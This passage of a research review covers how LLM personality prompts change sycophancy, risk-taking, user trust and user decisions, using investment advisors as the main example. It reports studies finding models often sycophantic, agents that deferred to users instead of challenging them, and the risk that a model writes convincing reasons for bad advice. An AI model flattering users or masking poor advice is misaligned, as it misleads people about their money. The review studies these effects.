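Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, they were often sycophantic and rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model. This is more encouraging than the results for GPT-4o mini and Llama, although the tests were different.

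The instruction also made seven of the eight models significantly worse at validating users who deserved it, and about half of the new failures were severe. The wording was only part of the cause, since a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still caused more of these failures in two of the four models that received it. An advisor with such a prompt might correct one client's false belief about dividends but lecture another whose worry about debt was reasonable.

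*FIGS* changed the instruction about accuracy and examined the effect on warmth, the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues did. It shows that accuracy and warmth are still linked in current models, but not how many errors a cheerful personality prompt would cause.

### Models that play investors

Personality prompts can also change the investments a model chooses for itself. *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* (Borman, Pizzato and colleagues, 2024) tested 243 personalities on GPT-4, one for each combination of low, medium and high on the Big Five traits. Each persona had $1,000 to put into one of five imaginary companies, and was given each company's return and the chance of losing the whole investment.

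Three of the companies had the same expected value, meaning the average result over many tries. Diamond offered a 5% return with a 10% chance of loss, Platinum 35% with a 30% chance, and Emerald 89% with a 50% chance:

0.9 × $1,050 = 0.7 × $1,350 = 0.5 × $1,890 = $945

Three of the companies had the same average loss, so a persona's choice among them showed its appetite for risk. Keeping the $1,000 would have been the best decision, but the task did not offer that option. The other two companies were worse bets, one with an environmental appeal and one with cutting-edge technology.

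Personas high in openness or extroversion took more risk, and those high in conscientiousness, agreeableness or neuroticism took less. All five effects matched earlier research on people. Extroverted personas also did less research before investing, and conscientious ones did more. In the 2025 advisor experiment, the extroverted profile had four of the five trait levels linked to more risk-taking. The exception was its high agreeableness, which is linked to less.

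Telling a model directly what attitude to take toward risk has a large effect on its answers. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models fill in the broker Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire 100 times for each prompt. The table gives the average risk tolerance scores, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

| Model | No attitude given | "Risk-averse" | "Risk-neutral" | "Risk-seeking" |
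|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 11.4 | 21.7 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 9.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.7 | 9.0 | 21.8 | 38.5 |

These scores partly repeat the prompt. The answers about time are more interesting because Cho and colleagues did not mention time in the prompt. GPT-4o gave a longer investment period as a risk-seeker than as a risk-averse investor, while Gemini gave a much shorter one as a risk-seeker.

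*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared Big Five personality statements with direct statements about risk, such as an instruction to lean toward the safer option. On the study's scale, the models' risk-taking ranged from 0.07 to 0.92 with the personality statements and from 0.00 to 1.35 with the direct ones. The personality statements also unintentionally changed how the models learned from experience. Personality is therefore a fairly strong but imprecise way to control risk-taking. A developer who adds "outgoing" to a prompt to change the model's tone could also make it somewhat more willing to take risks.

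### Playing an investor and advising one

In the studies by Borman and Cho and their colleagues, the models played investors, so the results don't show that an outgoing advisor recommends riskier investments. A model that plays a cautious investor should choose cautiously, so a large effect of the prompt counts as success. An advisor, however, gives advice about someone else's money. Its recommendation to a given client should be the same whether its personality is bold or timid, so a large effect of personality would be a fault.

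A simple formula makes the difference clear. Let *s* be the share of a portfolio that the advisor recommends putting into stocks:

*s* = *a* + *bC* + *dP*

Here *C* is the client's risk tolerance, *P* is the advisor's personality (1 for outgoing, 0 for reserved), and *a* is a starting level. For a good advisor, *b* is positive and *d* is zero. Cho and colleagues argue that if persona prompts work, models will be able to give advice that matches an investor's preferences. But their experiment had no client, so it can't measure *b* or *d*, or show whether a model that convincingly plays a nervous investor also gives nervous investors good advice.

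*One Size Fits None* (2026) studied models as advisors and found that their recommendations depended overwhelmingly on the client's stated risk tolerance (a large *b* in the formula). Age, income, investment horizon and the need for ready cash had little influence, although suitability rules treat them as central.

Personality could therefore change a recommendation indirectly. Suppose an outgoing advisor asks a student about risk so cheerfully that the student claims to be comfortable with large losses. The advisor then recommends more stocks because *C* has gone up, even if *d* is zero. If the advisor also pays little attention to the student's need for the money for tuition in six months, nothing will offset the increase. None of these studies tested whether this happens, but researchers could easily do so by having outgoing and reserved advisors question the same simulated clients and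 comparing the risk tolerance that each advisor records.

### How to separate manner from content

When users of an outgoing advisor choose differently from users of a reserved one, the cause may be the advisor's tone or the facts it left out. To find out which, researchers would need an experiment that varies only the style and keeps the facts and recommendation the same. They would first write a plain answer about a company, including its drawbacks and a recommendation. A model would then rewrite it in an outgoing style and a reserved style. Readers who had not seen the original would list the facts, risks and recommendation in each version, and the researchers would discard any pair whose lists didn't match. Finally, they would randomly assign users to one of the two styles.

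Checking rewritten replies matters because rewriting can do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve every fact when it made replies warmer, and they checked a sample of 50, but models trained on those replies still became less accurate.

A more informative version would also vary the content of the advice, with four groups of users. The percentages below are invented and show how many in each group would buy the shares.

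| Style | Answer mentions the loan | Answer leaves out the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 40% | 55% |
| Outgoing | 43% | 58% |

Without instructions about whether to mention the loan, a reserved advisor might mention it and an outgoing one might leave it out. An ordinary comparison of the two would find a gap of 18 points (58% against 40%), but it couldn't separate the effect of the cheerful tone from the effect of omitting the loan. Comparing the four groups shows that tone accounts for only 3 points and the omission for 15, so the company could keep the cheerful tone and require the advisor to mention debts.

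Keeping the advice the same across personalities is harder in real conversations, because users ask follow-up questions and the answers soon diverge. One solution is to have one model write the content of each answer and a second model, which never sees the user's question, rewrite it in the assigned style. Expressions of doubt are a more difficult problem, because changing "the company may struggle to repay" to "the company will struggle to repay" changes the claim as well as the tone. Researchers would have to keep every "may" and "probably" fixed and vary only things like greetings, exclamation marks and praise. The personalities would then differ less than Takayanagi and colleagues' two advisors did, so the experiment would need more participants.

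Rahman and colleagues came fairly close to this design in their experiment with drug-company stocks, and found no reliable effect of style on users' rankings. But a company choosing which of two finished advisors to release would still need the ordinary comparison, because its customers would get the tone and the omissions together.

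## How personality changes users' trust and satisfaction

Users usually can't separate an advisor's tone from its omissions when they encounter both together. To notice that an advisor has left out a company's debts, a user has to know about the debts already. A later gain or loss doesn't show whether the advisor left something out, either. But users can tell within a minute whether an advisor is clear, polite and confident, so they may judge its advice by its manner.

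Clients of human advisers also have difficulty judging the quality of advice. *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2014) cites a field study in which Australia's securities regulator recruited consumers to report on their meetings with financial advisers. More than 80% of them trusted the adviser they met, but the regulator judged that only 5% had received good advice.

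### First impressions of human advisers

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment to see how such trust forms, published as *First Impressions Matter*. They showed 1,274 Australians videos of two advisers, played by professional actors, who disagreed about four financial topics. Only one adviser was right on each topic, and participants chose whose advice to follow. Each correct choice earned them an entry in a draw for A$50.

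Two of the topics were easy (paying off a credit card and combining retirement accounts) and two were hard (index fund fees and diversification). Participants chose the good advice 83% of the time overall. Some advisers were right only about the two easy topics. When these advisers began with an easy topic, participants rated them about as trustworthy and competent as advisers who were right every time.

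The order of the advice also affected participants' ratings. Among advisers who were right about one easy and one hard topic, participants gave higher ratings to those who began with correct advice on an easy topic than to those who began with incorrect advice on one.

Agnew and colleagues explain this with a model by Fryer, Harms and Jackson, in which people interpret unclear evidence to fit what they already believe. Suppose a client starts out thinking an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and that correct advice is three times as likely to come from a good one. After one clearly correct answer, the odds are 3 to 1 that the adviser is good, or 75%. Two more answers that the client can't judge should leave the odds unchanged, but a client who counts both as correct because the adviser already seems good will reach 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. If the first answer had been clearly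 wrong, the client would count the two unclear answers as wrong too, and end up only 4% confident that the adviser is good. In a follow-up study, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that the choices of almost two-thirds of participants fitted a model of this kind.

Participants in this experiment formed first impressions of the advice rather than the adviser's manner. The actors used the same words in the same tone, and the director reshot the videos until they matched. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a cheerful greeting would have the same lasting effect as a correct first answer. Participants did, however, use cues unrelated to the advice. A label reading "Certified Financial Planner" made them about five percentage points more likely to choose an adviser, whether or not the advice was right. That qualification is real, but people are poor at telling real credentials from invented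 ones. When the researchers asked which of 11 credentials suggested good advice, the second and third most popular were fake.

### Trust can make a risk feel smaller

*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) presents a model in which an investment feels less risky to clients when a manager they trust handles it, much as a patient may feel calmer about treatment from a familiar doctor. Clients will pay extra for such a manager, so managers can charge more than their costs.

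A textbook formula shows how this works, although it leaves out most of the model. The share of savings that an investor puts into stocks is

*x* = (*R* − *f*) / (*av*)

where *R* is the expected return above cash, *f* is the manager's fee, *v* is how large the risk feels (measured as a variance) and *a* is how much the investor dislikes risk. Take *R* as 6%, *a* as 3 and the true variance as 0.04, which means that stock returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year.

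| | Fee | Felt variance | Share in stocks | Expected gain over cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing alone | 0% | 0.04 | 50% | 3.0% |
| With a manager the client doesn't trust | 1% | 0.04 | 42% | 2.1% |
| With a manager the client trusts | 1% | 0.02 | 83% | 4.2% |

The trusted manager does nothing except charge a fee, so the client's money in stocks earns one percentage point less than the market. The client still expects to end up richer than by investing alone, because trusting the manager makes them comfortable buying more stocks. This is why investors in the model prefer to hire managers even though managers underperform the market after fees.

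However, trust has only changed how the risk feels to the client. The annual standard deviation of the client's savings has risen from 10% to about 17%. That increase may be fine for someone who keeps too much in cash, but not for the student with tuition to pay.

Weber, Germann and Loos, in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested in a laboratory whether a money manager's trustworthiness affects how much risk investors take. Participants first played a game in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. They then invested through managers who had been more or less trustworthy in that game. They took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy managers, even when those managers charged more.

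*Money Doctors* also predicts that managers will pander to clients' mistaken beliefs. In the 2012 version, Gennaioli and colleagues add that managers don't correct these beliefs, because agreeing with trusting clients is profitable. A company that sells an LLM advisor could have the same incentive not to reduce the advisor's sycophancy.

None of this research varied an adviser's personality. Experiments on chatbots can test whether a chatbot's manner produces trust in the first place.

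### Low, medium and high expression

Rahman and Desai tested this with their three chatbots, each with all five traits set low, medium or high by the method described earlier. They recruited 150 American adults and gave each version to 50 of them. Participants had ten minutes to plan a day trip to New York, including a neighbourhood, a place to rest, activities and transport.

Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* quotes the chatbots' replies to a question about culture in Manhattan. All three suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The low version listed them in one plain sentence and asked, "Any of these interest you?" The high version began, "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!"

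Participants then rated the chatbot, using seven-point scales for enjoyment, trust and intention to adopt it, and five-point scales for the other measures. The table shows medians for likeability and averages for everything else.

| Rating | Low | Medium | High | *p*, medium vs low | *p*, medium vs high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| Enjoyment | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
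| Human-likeness | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 0.005 | 0.115 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| Trust | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 | 0.011 | 0.379 |
| Likeability | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 | <0.001 | 0.006 |

The medium chatbot outscored the low one on all six ratings, but it outscored the high one only on intelligence and likeability. The low and high chatbots did not differ significantly on any of them.

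Users rated the medium chatbot significantly more intelligent than the high one (corrected p = 0.039). Rahman and Desai give their significance threshold as 0.017, which is 0.05 divided by the three pairs of chatbots, but they had already multiplied the p-values in the table by three, so the right threshold is 0.05. Their correction doesn't account for testing six ratings, but all six overall tests of the three groups remain significant after a Holm correction.

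Participants preferred the medium chatbot even though fewer of its users finished planning within the ten minutes (41 of 50, compared with 44 for the low version and 45 for the high one). Their comments were mostly about the chatbots' manner. Some found the low version flat, while one user of the high version called it "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader.

### Is there an inverted U for trust?

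Rahman and Desai describe their results as an inverted U, in which ratings rise as personality gets stronger and then fall when it is too strong. That is a fair description of the ratings for likeability and perceived intelligence.

It is premature to conclude that trust follows an inverted U, rising from low to medium personality expression and falling from medium to high. Trust did differ across the three groups (p = 0.015), and the choice of chatbot explained about 4% of the variation (eta squared = 0.043). But the fall from medium to high was 0.27 points, and a rough 95% confidence interval based on the published averages runs from −0.12 to 0.66. Trust may therefore drop at high expression or level off. An experiment would need about 210 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.27 points.

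For a company setting up an advisor, it matters whether trust levels off or falls when the advisor is very expressive. If trust levels off, a very expressive advisor is somewhat less likeable than a moderate one but just as trusted. If trust falls, that lower trust gives users some protection against an advisor that is too expressive.

### Agreeableness, extroversion and the evidence an assistant gives

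In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) changed one trait at a time instead of all five together. Their 140 participants, older Americans with an average age of 66, watched illustrated scenes of a man called Arthur at home with a voice assistant. The assistant gave Arthur a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. Each participant heard one of four versions of the assistant, which had high agreeableness, low agreeableness, high extroversion or low extroversion.

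GPT-5 wrote the explanations, and all four versions cited the same facts. To explain a reminder about the trash, the agreeable assistant said, "I thought a reminder now might be helpful," while the disagreeable one said, "Take it out now." The researchers used one synthetic voice with a neutral emotional setting throughout, so only the wording differed.

Listeners rated the agreeable version higher than the disagreeable one on six of seven measures: empathy, likeability, trust, intention to adopt, reliance, and satisfaction with the explanation. The effect size for trust was 0.33, which means that in a random pair of listeners, one from each group, the one with the agreeable assistant would give the higher trust rating about twice as often as the lower.

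The exception was perceived intelligence, on which the two versions scored almost the same. Nearly two-fifths of all intelligence scores were at the top of the scale, which could have hidden a small difference. Still, Mathur and colleagues compared the effects directly and found that agreeableness affected empathy scores more than intelligence scores (p = 0.006).

Extroversion made no overall difference to any rating, even though people in a separate check could tell the outgoing version from the reserved one 88% of the time. It did affect which evidence listeners trusted more. Half of the explanations cited Arthur's past conversations with the assistant, and half cited live data, such as a sensor reading showing that the bin was full. When the reserved assistant cited live data, trust was 0.31 points higher on a five-point scale than when it cited past conversations. For the outgoing assistant,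 there was practically no difference (−0.03).

Mathur and colleagues suggest that short, matter-of-fact sentences may have made the sensor data seem like direct evidence. If so, a reserved investment advisor might gain more than an outgoing one from quoting a company's latest accounts. But the sensor data mattered mostly in emergencies, such as a possible fire, where current information is obviously better, and made no clear difference in routine reminders. Choosing a stock fund is rarely an emergency, so the effect may not carry over to investment advice.

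The study didn't include a neutral assistant, so it can't show whether kindness raised trust or rudeness lowered it. Participants' comments suggest that rudeness lowered it, as several people called the disagreeable assistant condescending or snarky. Participants were also judging how an assistant treated someone else. They might be more forgiving of a blunt assistant that prevented a fire in their own kitchen, or much less forgiving of one that nagged them every day.

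### Financial advice that sounds like an AI, an expert or a peer

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, studied manner in financial advice. They wrote eight scenarios about decisions such as repaying a credit card, buying travel insurance or holding too much of one stock. For each, ChatGPT produced an answer in the style of a neutral AI assistant. The researchers then rewrote it by hand in two other styles:

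- A financial planner's style, which was measured and professional, with principles and trade-offs spelled out.
- An online community's style, which was chatty and informal, with personal experience and rules of thumb.

The facts, numbers and recommendation were meant to stay the same across styles. Three people who didn't know the intended styles checked the texts and agreed that the recommendation stayed the same in all eight scenarios. In five scenarios, they noticed potentially important extra information, mostly in the community versions, because it is hard to add an anecdote without adding content.

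The researchers also showed some participants the correct source of the advice, some no source, and some a wrong one, such as an AI label on advice in a planner's style. Each of the 285 participants, all American adults, rated four pieces of advice.

| Rating, compared with AI style | Expert style | Community style |
|---|---|---|
| Message (easy to read, well reasoned, relevant) | +0.33 | +0.22 |
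| Worry that the advice is harmful or misleading | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| How knowledgeable the source seems | +0.14 | −0.17 |

These differences are in standard deviations, and all six are statistically significant. Users also trusted the expert style more than the AI style. They did not trust the community style more than the AI style, perhaps because its advantage in readability and its disadvantage in apparent knowledge cancelled out.

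The lower worry about harm is close to what *Money Doctors* predicts. The recommendation was the same, but people felt safer with it when it sounded like a professional's. This did no damage here because the researchers had checked that all the advice was sound, but that also means the experiment can't show whether people would have felt equally safe with a mistake in the same style.

How the source was labeled mattered less than its style. Calling the source an expert made it seem more knowledgeable (by 0.23 standard deviations compared with no label) and improved ratings of the message. Calling it an AI or an online community did not significantly change how people judged the message, its risks or the source's knowledge, but the community label made them slightly more willing to follow the advice (by 0.19 standard deviations). The effects of style and label were roughly additive, so a label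 did not cancel the effect of a professional tone. A small notice that an advisor is an AI may therefore do little to stop users from treating it as an expert.

Participants also ranked all three styles for a new scenario, and 47% put the expert style first, 29% the community style and 24% the AI style. The proportions were similar when participants saw no labels. But agreement among participants was weak, at 0.065 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

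Kapadia and colleagues report that their full model explains 76% of the variation in trust, while style, labels, the kind of decision and familiarity with it together explain 11%. The difference is less impressive than it looks because the full model predicts trust from other opinions that the same person gave about the same advice, including its overall quality. Somebody who thinks advice is excellent will naturally say they trust it. The 11% is a better guide to how much a designer could change, and style accounts for only part of it.

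These styles don't match the Big Five traits exactly. The planner is orderly and thorough, like a conscientious advisor, but it isn't anxious or disagreeable. By contrast, the conscientious profile in the 2025 advisor experiment was thorough but also anxious and disagreeable. Those last two traits, rather than its thoroughness, may have made users less willing to use that advisor.

### Should the advisor match the user?

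If preferences differ this much, a company might vary the advisor's personality from customer to customer. It could base the choice on similarity-attraction, the theory that people like others who resemble them. An outgoing customer, for example, would get an outgoing advisor.

Rahman and Desai review research on matching an assistant's personality to the user's, which began well before LLMs. Nass and Lee found that extroverts preferred an extroverted computer voice, though the effect was weaker in text. Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a service chatbot matched their own level of extroversion. By contrast, Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented theirs. Spagnolli and colleagues matched a health assistant to users' Big Five profiles and found no significant benefit.

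The closest of these studies to advice-giving is a 2024 experiment by Kuhail and colleagues with an advising chatbot. They tested matching the chatbot's personality to the user's separately for extroversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and found significant effects mainly for extroversion. A plausible reason is that people differ in how chatty they want an advisor to be, but hardly anyone wants a careless or unpleasant one, even if they are careless or unpleasant themselves. Völkel and Kaya found roughly this for agreeableness, as most users disliked disagreeable chatbots whatever their own personality.

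Rahman and Desai add their own evidence for matching. They gave participants a personality test and calculated how close each person was to the chatbot they used:

alignment = 1 − *d* / √80

where *d* is the distance between the two sets of five trait scores and √80 is the largest possible distance. Better-aligned users gave higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. For trust it was 0.29.

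Most of the correlation between alignment and ratings probably reflects which chatbot people used. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average participant scored 4.1 for openness, 3.7 for conscientiousness, 2.6 for extroversion, 4.0 for agreeableness and 3.5 for emotional stability. The formula gives that person an alignment of about 0.80 with the medium chatbot, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. Because the medium chatbot was both the most popular and the closest to the average participant, alignment would correlate with ratings even if nobody cared whether the chatbot's personality was like their own.

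Rahman and Desai checked for this by comparing people who used the same chatbot. In that comparison, alignment explained only a further 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was significant by one test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.084). It added nothing significant for the other ratings they report. So the Northeastern Global News headline, that people prefer chatbots with traits like their own, is too strong.

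They also conclude that designers should concentrate on matching extroversion and emotional stability. For trust, there is little basis for singling out any trait, because the correlations between mismatch and trust are too similar to rank. They were −0.20 for extroversion and openness, −0.19 for agreeableness and emotional stability, and −0.15 for conscientiousness. These correlations also have the same problem as the overall score.

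Small samples may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Suppose that outgoing users give an outgoing advisor 5.6 for trust and a reserved one 5.0, while reserved users give them 5.2 and 5.4. The matching effect is the difference between the two gaps:

(5.6 − 5.0) − (5.2 − 5.4) = 0.8

Each of those four averages comes from a quarter of the sample, and the errors in all four add up. So detecting a matching effect takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large overall preference for one advisor. Few of these experiments would have had enough participants. In the 240-person experiment with drug-company stocks, an AI did adapt its style to each user, but this had no detectable effect on trust.

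An alternative is to let users choose the personality. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust eight aspects of a chatbot's personality with sliders during the conversation. Participants' preferences changed with the task, but in every task they wanted a chatbot that was engaged, helpful and decent. They valued the control and reported more trust. The drawback for a financial advisor is that a user could turn down its caution just before asking about a risky stock.

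### What holds across tasks

The tasks in these experiments range from trip planning to kitchen fires, and the researchers worded their questions differently. The table shows the main comparisons. The last column covers perceived intelligence and knowledge, the ratings closest to trust in competence.

| Comparison | Liking | General trust | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium vs low expression (trip) | Higher | Higher | Higher |
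| Medium vs high expression (trip) | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| Agreeable vs disagreeable (home assistant) | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Outgoing vs reserved (home assistant) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Expert vs AI style (finance) | Not measured | Higher | Higher |

The evidence for an effect is stronger for agreeableness than for any other single trait. Users like and trust an assistant less when it is blunt or bossy. However, most commercial chatbots are already polite, and none of the evidence here shows that making a polite advisor even warmer would increase trust. The trip-planning results suggest that users like a chatbot less when it expresses its personality very strongly.

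Extroversion has less predictable effects. It had no average effect among older adults, yet it is the trait with the most support for matching the assistant's personality to the user's. Both could be true if some people like an outgoing assistant and others dislike it about equally. In the 2025 advisor experiment, the extroverted profile raised participants' willingness to use the advisor but hardly changed emotional trust. That profile was also the more agreeable one, so its appeal may have had little to do with extroversion.

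Users' trust in an advisor's competence seems to depend more on the reasons it gives. Older adults thought the assistant was more intelligent when it cited sensor data in an emergency, but not when it was kinder. In the financial study, the style that laid out principles and trade-offs seemed the most knowledgeable. This is encouraging, since reasons are at least relevant to whether advice is good. But it is also easy to exploit, because a language model can write a professional-sounding explanation for a bad recommendation.

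Emotional trust is harder to describe specifically because the questionnaires here, including Rahman and Desai's, measure trust in general, and a person could answer by thinking of either comfort or competence. Agreeableness raised trust and empathy but did not change perceived intelligence, so it probably raised trust by making users more comfortable. In *Money Doctors*, this kind of comfort is enough to make a client take more risk.

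All of the chatbot ratings come from a single session. Mathur and colleagues mention an earlier study by Shahid and colleagues in which older adults tried assistants with different personalities in a laboratory and, for longer, at home. Their preferences differed between the two settings.

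## Whether personality changes what users decide or produce

Several experiments recorded both how participants rated a chatbot and what they did when giving money to a charity, making advertisements, trading imaginary assets or choosing an investment portfolio. On the whole, the chatbot's manner changed ratings more reliably than behaviour, and in one experiment the two seemed to move in opposite directions. The clearest evidence of harm to financial decisions comes from an older study, in which investors accepted unsuitable portfolios far more often from a chatty advisor than from an online form.

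### Charity chatbots that users trusted less

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots on 360 people from Britain and the EU. Each chatbot ran on GPT-4o and asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The prompts gave each one a different combination of three traits: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. About 45 people talked to each chatbot for three minutes, then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give to the charity.

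In a separate check, 193 people tried to identify the chatbots' traits. They recognised optimism or pessimism 89% of the time and emotional or rational reasoning 74% of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59% of the time. When a submissive chatbot was also optimistic, fewer than one person in four noticed its submissiveness. The experiment is therefore a poor test of authority, though it tests pessimism well.

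Donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbots (p = 0.07). When Genç and colleagues analyzed each trait separately, only pessimism came close to a statistically significant effect, with users of the pessimistic chatbots giving somewhat more (p = 0.05). The difference appears small. Based on the published test result, a randomly chosen user of a pessimistic chatbot would have given more than a randomly chosen user of the other chatbots about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The rough 95% confidence interval runs from 50% (no difference) to 62%.

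Pessimism may well increase donations, but there are other reasons to treat this experiment as weak evidence for it. Testing three traits calls for a stricter significance threshold of about 0.017, and the p-value for pessimism is above that. Genç and colleagues had also predicted that optimistic chatbots would raise more. An experiment would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, more than twice as many as took part.

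The evidence on ratings is stronger. Users of the pessimistic chatbots rated them 0.22 points lower for trust (p = 0.02) and 0.37 points lower for competence (p < 0.001). These users also reported feeling much worse.

### How lower trust can go with larger donations

Participants who trusted their chatbot more also gave more. In a statistical model that included four ratings of the chatbot, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. If trust and perceived competence caused people to give, the pessimistic chatbots should have lost money by lowering both:

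0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 = €0.55

Their users should have given about 55 cents less, but they tended to give more.

Both findings can be true because one compares people and the other compares chatbots. People who trust chatbots may also be more generous or care more about wildlife. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

| | Optimistic chatbot | Pessimistic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting, generous user | Trust 4.0, gives €7.00 | Trust 3.8, gives €7.50 |
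| Wary, careful user | Trust 2.0, gives €3.00 | Trust 1.8, gives €3.50 |

Of the two users, the one who trusts the chatbot two points more gives €4 more, whichever chatbot they both use. But switching either user from the optimistic chatbot to the pessimistic one lowers that user's trust by 0.2 points and raises their donation by 50 cents. A charity that knew only that users with more trust donate more would choose the optimistic chatbot and raise less money.

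The order of the questions may also have strengthened the link between trust and donations. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding how much to give, so those who gave more may have rated it as more trustworthy to justify their donation.

Genç and colleagues suggest that pessimism might make people give more because people who feel bad help others in order to feel better, a theory that psychologists still dispute. They didn't test whether mood caused the difference. But participants in a better mood tended to donate more, although that correlation could be misleading in the same way as the one with trust.

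A simpler possibility is that the difference came from what the chatbots said about the cause, not from their manner. The pessimistic chatbots had instructions to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic ones told success stories. A donor who hears that a charity is already succeeding may conclude that it needs the money less.

A gloomy investment advisor might similarly frighten a client into selling when the market falls, even if the client rates it less trustworthy than a cheerful one.

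### Advertisements made with AI agents

Ju and Aral randomised each of the five traits separately and gave their 1,258 participants a longer, more practical task. Each person had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a real think tank's annual report with an AI agent running on GPT-4o. The agent could see the whole workspace, chat, rewrite the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit the result.

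Together they made 7,266 advertisements. Another 1,168 people rated the text, the image and how likely they were to click, each on a seven-point scale. At least three people rated each advertisement. The raters hadn't talked to the agents, so an agent's personality could affect their ratings only through the advertisement itself.

Advertisement text was better when the agent was high in extroversion (p < 0.05) and worse when it was high in conscientiousness (p < 0.01). Both results remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. The traits were randomised separately, so the effect of conscientiousness, for example, can't come from conscientious agents also being less agreeable.

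### Why conscientious agents did worse here

In the 2025 advisor experiment, participants' stock rankings were closer to the expert's when they used the conscientious advisor. Conscientious agents made advertisements worse, however. The finance result could easily have been due to chance, which is one possible explanation for the difference. Even if both results are real, they don't contradict each other.

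The tasks had different scoring criteria. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and lively writing helps make text engaging. A stock ranking scored high if it fit an investor's needs, and enthusiasm for a company doesn't make its shares suitable for someone who wants steady dividends.

The agents also had different roles. An agent that rewrites an advertisement puts its style directly into the text, while an investment advisor's style can affect a ranking only through the user, who reads the advice and decides. Careful, slightly dull wording is a fault in an advertisement but can be what an investor needs when reading about a company's debts.

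Finally, the two experiments used "conscientious" differently. Ju and Aral measured the effect of conscientiousness by itself, whereas the finance experiment combined it with four other traits. For example, the conscientious advisor's anxiety about risks, rather than its orderliness, might explain why its users ranked stocks better.

### Some pairings of people and agents did badly

Ju and Aral mainly wanted to know whether the best agent depends on the person. Before the task, they measured each participant's Big Five traits with ten questions. They then tested all 25 pairings of a human trait with an agent trait.

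Extroverted people with conscientious agents had the worst result for rated quality, at −0.39 standard deviations. The next worst were conscientious people with agreeable agents (−0.29) and neurotic people with conscientious agents (−0.26).

The −0.39 is the difference in a conscientious agent's effect between the most and least extroverted people possible on the questionnaire. It does not mean that the average extrovert's advertisements were 0.39 standard deviations worse. On the seven-point scale, the difference is a little under 0.6 points. For two people a quarter of the extroversion scale apart, it would be only about 0.14 points.

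Extroverted people wrote better text with extroverted agents, and conscientious people made better text and images with conscientious agents. But open-minded people also wrote better text with conscientious agents, so matching people with similar agents would miss some good pairings. Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference explains the pattern, and that they could not have fully predicted which pairings would work.

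Participants did not reliably notice when they had a bad partner. They answered 35 questions about teamwork afterwards, and none of the 25 pairings had a significant effect on these ratings after correction. The largest effects on the social side of teamwork were about 0.20 standard deviations. Similarly, most ratings in the finance experiment did not reflect the benefit of personalised advice. However, the experiment was better at detecting differences in advertisement quality than in teamwork, because each person filled in only one teamwork questionnaire but usually made several advertisements, each rated by several people.

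To find out why the three worst pairings did badly, Ju and Aral had a language model label the chat logs. In each of these pairings, the agent challenged its partner slightly less and followed directions slightly more than an agent low in the same trait. Ju and Aral suggest that these agents may have been too sycophantic, as other models became after warmth training. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing how often an agent objects.

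### From ratings to clicks on X

Ju and Aral also ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X in early 2025. These and advertisements by pairs of people were shown nearly 5 million times in total. A rise of one standard deviation in rated text quality went with a 7.0% higher click-through rate (the share of viewers who click), and the same rise in rated image quality went with a 3.9% lower cost per click.

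They combine the two results to estimate what the worst pairing would cost an advertiser:

0.39 × 7.0% ≈ 2.7%

An advertisement that 1% of viewers would have clicked would instead get clicks from about 0.97%. That could matter to a large advertiser, but the estimate again compares the two ends of the extroversion scale, and it assumes that better text causes the extra clicks. X also decides who sees each advertisement, which makes the causes harder to separate. The field test shows that the raters' opinions predict real behaviour reasonably well, but the 2.7% effect of personality on clicks was calculated by multiplication, not measured directly.

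The agents' personalities also showed only faintly in their messages. Ju and Aral scored the messages for features such as exclamation marks, cautious words and requests for permission. The high and low settings of each trait differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. If you picked one message from each setting at random, the "high" one would show more of the trait about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the setting made no difference.

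The measured difference in messages was small, but the advertisements differed noticeably. The prompt may have mainly affected what the agents did in the workspace, which these scores don't cover, or the scores may have counted the wrong features of the messages. If neither is true, the large pairing effects are harder to believe, and a replication with stronger prompts would be valuable.

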